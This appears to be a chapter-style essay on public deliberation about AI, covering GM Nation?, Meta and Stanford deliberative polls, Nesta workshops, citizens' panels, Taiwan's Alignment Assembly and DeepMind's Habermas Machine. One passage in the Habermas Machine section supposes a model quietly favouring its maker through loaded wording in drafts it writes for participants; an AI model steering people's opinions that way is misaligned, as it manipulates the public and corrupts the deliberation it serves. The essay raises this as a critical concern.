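A government can also ask people to study a technology together and then say what they think. Such exercises on AI have usually left participants better informed, somewhat more favourable to particular uses, and firm about the safeguards they want. They have seldom produced agreement that the risks are acceptable, and few non-participants hear about them. Britain ran into most of these difficulties in 2003, when it held a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops.

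### GM Nation?

The debate, called GM Nation?, took place in June and July 2003, alongside a scientific review and an economic assessment. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, its official but independent evaluators, record that the government promised to consider ordinary people's views as well as expert advice before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. Gaskell (2004) writes in *Science policy and society* that the organisers wanted to tell ministers about the "nature and spectrum" of opinion, particularly at the grass roots.

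Anyone could attend the roughly 675 open meetings and fill in a questionnaire there or online. The organisers collected more than 36,000 questionnaires. Over half of the respondents wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain, and 86 per cent disliked the idea of eating GM food.

But people who attend an open meeting about crop genetics are unusual, so the organisers also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue. These recruits met in ten small groups, spent two weeks reading and talking to friends, and met again. At first their views were less firm than those at the open meetings. By the second session they saw more promise in medical uses but were also more worried about the risks.

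The organisers presented these groups as a control on the open meetings, and concluded that the general public did not have very different values from the activists. According to the Open University, two critics, Campbell and Townsend, challenged this, and the organisers then played down the claim and said the groups were useful for tracking how views developed over the fortnight. They were right to play it down, because a control group would have had no information or discussion, and even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

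In *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) made a better comparison by setting the open questionnaires against a representative sample of 1,363 people. In that sample, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and many of the rest had mixed feelings. Opinion at the open meetings therefore leaned the same way as public opinion, but much more strongly. Horlick-Jones and colleagues considered the process innovative, but they also questioned how far the participants represented the public and found other important flaws.

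The debate was also poorly timed. A news report reposted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) notes that results from three years of farm trials were due a month after the debate's report. In March 2004 the government, relying mainly on those trials, approved one GM maize with conditions and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. The manufacturer withdrew the maize three weeks later, so nobody knows whether the public would have accepted the decision.

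### Choosing people by lot

A mini-public reduces the problem of who turns up by choosing people at random. The organisers usually take five steps:

1. They invite a large random sample, then draw from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region.
2. They give everyone a briefing that people on different sides have checked for balance.
3. They divide participants into small groups, with a moderator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
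4. They let the groups question experts who disagree with one another.
5. They survey participants before and after.

Citizens' juries and assemblies end by writing joint recommendations, which gives their members a reason to compromise. A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, ends with a private questionnaire. Participants don't have to agree with each other, so any convergence in their answers is more likely to reflect what they believe.

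According to Longterm Wiki's *Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin's method is supposed to reveal what the public would think if it had the chance to become informed, which can differ greatly from what it thinks now. Suppose that 40 per cent of a random sample support licences for AI companies before a weekend of deliberation and 60 per cent support them afterwards. If everyone in the country could spend such a weekend, about 60 per cent might support licences, but actual public support is still 40 per cent. The 60 per cent figure may help a minister who wants to know which policy would survive scrutiny, but a minister who needs to win a vote that week has to work with 40 per cent support.

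News can also change people's minds during an exercise. Careful organisers therefore survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, and calculate:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support rises from 40 to 60 per cent among participants and from 40 to 45 per cent among controls, deliberation has added 15 points.

Deliberation does not reliably bring people's views closer together. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency for the views of small-group members to converge. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that after deliberating, more participants ranked the options along a shared scale, such as from strict to lenient, which is closer to meta-consensus. The effect was greatest on issues that had received little public attention.

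### Deliberative polls on chatbots and agents

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, held deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people discussed 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Another 1,108 served as controls. The American participants answered as follows on four of the proposals:

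| Chatbots should use... | For, before | For, after | Against, before | Against, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past conversations, even without telling the user | 44% | 34% | 36% | 52% |
| past conversations, if the user knows and can delete them | 67% | 78% | 12% | 9% |
| the user's online activity | 47% | 43% | 34% | 38% |
| the user's online activity, with permission | 68% | 71% | 18% | 17% |

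Opinion on the secret use of past conversations reversed, but a third of participants still disagreed with the majority. Participants came close to consensus on conversations that users can delete, which 78 per cent supported and 9 per cent opposed. Those figures would meet the national thresholds suggested earlier for a consensus on AI rules, though not necessarily the thresholds for each group.

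Part of that rise came from people making up their minds. Before the weekend, 11 per cent of the Americans said they didn't know whether chatbots should use conversations that users can delete. Afterwards, fewer than 3 per cent said so. Among those with an opinion, support rose only from 75 to 80 per cent.

Some of the change in opinion also occurred among the controls, who did not deliberate. On secret use of past conversations, the Americans' average rating fell by almost one point on a scale from 0 to 10, while the controls' fell by nearly 0.4, so deliberation accounts for about 0.6. After this correction, opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount on eleven proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. With some 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two such results in each country. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion which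 survives the counter-arguments is also worth knowing. That is fair, but the Americans' final views were mostly the ones they had arrived with.

The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally converged, as a government would want. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. These figures are not corrected for changes among the controls.

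Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and they weighted the results by age, gender and education. But YouGov had to interview about 16,300 members of its online panels to find the 1,545 participants. Only a third of those interviewed were interested, and only 39 per cent of those invited came. Sixty per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting by age, gender and education cannot fully correct for a sample that overrepresents people who like chatbots.

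Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a second round, which involved nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many users of its products. The proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and nobody asked participants whether Meta's models were safe enough to release.

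By November 2025, Meta had five partners (Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) and the forum's subject was AI agents. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. This condition is useful because a company can build an approval step and an inspector can check that it exists. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the forum a blueprint for future collaboration, but names no product or policy that any of the six companies changed because of it.

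A month earlier the same laboratory had held a deliberative poll on a real law, Colorado's AI Act, which covers programs that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with 340 controls. Government Technology reports that the state's legislature had already postponed enforcement from February to June 2026, so the poll cannot have caused the delay. Legislators also could not have learned much from it about opinion in Colorado, since a sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

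### Judging AI in public services

The British government's two-hour discussion groups of 2023 were much lighter. Thinks Insight & Strategy did not survey opinion before and after, so nobody knows whether the discussions changed any minds. Participants were open to foundation models in public services if the results were accurate and a human was accountable for decisions. They were most comfortable with medical research and saw high risks in using the models to advise benefits claimants, where a mistake would harm a particular person. Few brought up human extinction, although researchers' warnings about it had just been in the news. The firm advised the government not to say that the models carried no risk, because people would not believe it.

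In May and June 2025 Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked 144 people to judge one AI tool. Consult uses a language model to sort the public's responses to government consultations into themes. Groups of about eight people watched videos, discussed the tool's benefits and risks, and voted, over three and a half hours. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* gives their views at the end:

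| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool will benefit this public service | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| I'm comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 24% | 34% |

Unlike the respondents to the opinion polls, these participants judged a particular system, Consult, and had much more information than a poll provides. They still did not agree that its risks were acceptable, even though Consult is an easy case because it makes no decisions about anyone. Participants agreed most about the rules, with 85 per cent putting human oversight among their three most important safeguards.

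Over the session, the share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34 to 45 per cent. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI social readiness* reports that the share who thought public bodies' use of AI would benefit society rose by 16 points. Nesta describes no control group, though outside news is unlikely to explain a change within one afternoon. The videos are a more serious concern, because the tool's developer supplied information for an independent expert's assessment and then helped to review the scripts for accuracy and balance. The sample also overrepresented the north-east of England, home to a quarter of participants but only about 4 per cent of the British population.

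The developer, a team inside the government, accepted all of Nesta's recommendations. It promised to look for ways people could manipulate the tool, to publish the tool's running costs, and to keep testing alternatives to OpenAI's model. That model had made many participants uneasy, but the team kept using it because it had performed best. The team also said that the exercise had confirmed many decisions it was already taking, so the participants' influence is hard to measure.

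Nesta requires a new assessment if the tool changes significantly. This keeps the public's approval up to date, but would be expensive for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

Nesta next held workshops on Magic Notes, a commercial program that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. After deliberating, 74 per cent of 137 participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. In a separate Nesta poll of 2,050 adults, 29 per cent supported the use of AI in social care, and 41 per cent called AI dangerous and didn't want it in the public sector at all. The questions differ too much for the figures to be compared directly. But a council that bought the program because of the workshop result would be using it among people who had not attended, and whose views were probably closer to those in the poll.

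Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues compared participants in a deliberative poll with a control group. According to the abstract published by Stanford CDDRL, those who learned about concrete cases became more supportive of using AI in decisions. But the GM groups of 2003 learned more and became more worried, so the effect of learning probably depends on the technology and on what people learn about it.

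Participants' influence is clearer when the organiser controls the decision. *Public dialogue on AI in local government* describes how ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, asked about 100 people in Cambridgeshire for their views, partly to set the criteria for choosing its own research projects.

### Panels that write recommendations

In the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together the People's Panel on AI, 11 members of the public from across England. They questioned experts, attended events around the summit and agreed on a list of recommendations. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the first as a global governing body for AI with citizens among its members. The panel agreed on its recommendations too late to affect the summit's declaration, which governments had signed on the first day.

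Two later panels had more time or better data. In Ireland, a jury of 24 met between September and December 2024 and called for strong laws on the ethical use of AI in healthcare, as reported in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland wrote 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) publishes alongside a survey of 734 residents outside the assembly. Both panels advised governments that had not committed to following their advice.

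Some politicians and academics want larger assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same idea appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, which reports on a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people. Its members had an interest in the subject and did not represent the public.

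Taiwan has the strongest claim to have changed a law through public deliberation about AI. Fraudsters there were using AI to make fake videos of famous people recommending investments. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers in March 2024 and, from the thousands who replied, chose 447 people who matched the population. They met online in small groups in what Tang calls an Alignment Assembly, run by the ministry with Stanford and a Taiwanese university. Tang says that more than 85 per cent were happy with the resulting package of policies and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that the package became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

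Survey results show that participants largely agreed before they met, and that discussion slightly reduced their agreement. *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a set of Japanese notes whose title means that calls for platform responsibility declined, quotes the ministry's figures. After deliberating, 85.3 per cent thought that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, down 3.2 points, and 85.5 per cent supported substantial fines, down 4.4 points. This is still useful to a government, which learned that most participants would continue to support these measures after a day of counter-arguments.

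Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July 2024 that made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements. But the government already had an anti-fraud programme, and police work or the platforms' own efforts may explain part of the fall in scams. Tang helped to create the assembly, so is not a neutral judge of it.

### The Habermas Machine

Small-group discussion is slow and needs good moderators. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* in which a language model did part of the work. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and open argument. It works like this:

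1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The language model drafts several statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts and selects those likely to appeal to the group as a whole.
4. The members rank the selected drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
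5. The language model revises the statement using the criticisms, and the members vote again.

Polis finds statements that several groups already support, whereas the Habermas Machine writes new ones. In total, 5,734 people in Britain took part in the machine's experiments. When a human mediator also wrote a statement, group members preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The lead is modest, and the mediators were participants with no professional training. Members rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased.

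Members also became less divided, with agreement within groups rising by about eight percentage points on average. That is like four in every hundred people changing sides on a question that had split the public evenly. The researchers found similar results with a representative sample of about 200 people. Their analysis of the wording showed that the revised statements incorporated the dissenters' criticisms while keeping to the majority's position.

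The system does not check facts, and members exchange written opinions through it instead of talking to each other. If all five members wrongly believed that a chatbot could not help anyone make a weapon, the system would write a clear statement of that belief, and they would probably like it. The system is therefore better suited to questions about rules, where people's values matter most, than to the question of whether an AI model is safe.

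A further objection is that the system could be biased on questions about AI. If a taskforce used it to ask whether Google should need a licence for its models, a Google model would draft the answers. The model could favour Google without stating anything false, for example by describing licences as "red tape" in one draft and "bureaucracy" in the next, and members can choose only among the drafts they see. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards.

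People who distrust AI may also refuse to take part, which would leave out the people whose agreement a government most needs. Organisers could reduce both problems by letting human writers compete with models from several companies, publishing every draft, and offering a version with no AI at all. The issue has already arisen in a milder form. Stanford's forum on AI agents used an AI-assisted platform to run its discussions, and Nesta used AI to help identify themes in what people had said about an AI tool designed for the same task.

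### Whether agreement leaves the room

A mini-public can influence other people only if they hear about it. In the survey that followed GM Nation?, about seven in ten people had never heard of the debate, even though it had included hundreds of public meetings. Having everyone deliberate would also be impractical. Nesta paid its online participants £70 each, and paying that to every adult in Britain would cost nearly £4 billion, excluding the cost of moderators.

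Referendums give the clearest comparison between the views of people who have deliberated and those of the wider public. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens to study voting systems for most of a year. Its members voted 146 to 7, or 95 per cent, for a new system. In a 2005 referendum 58 per cent of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60 per cent required, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39 per cent did. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that in 2005 voters who knew about the assembly, and saw its members as ordinary people like themselves, were more likely to vote for its proposal.

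Ireland's experience looks more encouraging, though its Citizens' Assembly probably did more to show politicians what voters would accept on abortion than to change what voters thought. In 2017, 64 per cent of the assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care by large margins, although another assembly had recommended changes in both areas. The government had altered that assembly's wording, so voters were not simply rejecting its advice.

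Oregon sends a mini-public's findings to every household with a voter, to inform people who did not take part. In 2010 a panel of 24 citizens studied a proposal for longer minimum prison sentences, and 21 of them opposed it. John Gastil and colleagues found in an experiment that people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the proposal. It still passed with 57 per cent of the vote, because too few voters read the statement or gave it enough weight to change the result.

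A taskforce could test its panel's influence before spending money on publicity. It would show half of a large random sample a one-page summary of what the panel heard, what it concluded and how many members disagreed, then ask everyone in the sample the same question about AI rules. The test would measure how far the summary persuades people who read it, but the taskforce would still need to find out how many people would read it at home.

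The wider public also notices whether a government acts on the advice. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere asked 3,102 Belgians to respond to descriptions of different ways of making a decision. Compared with when politicians had decided alone, people supported the political system more when the government adopted a mini-public's recommendations in full, and less when the government rejected them. A British panel might conclude that a model should stay off the market until its maker had fixed a fault, but AISI would have no power to act on that and would have to tell the panel so at the start.
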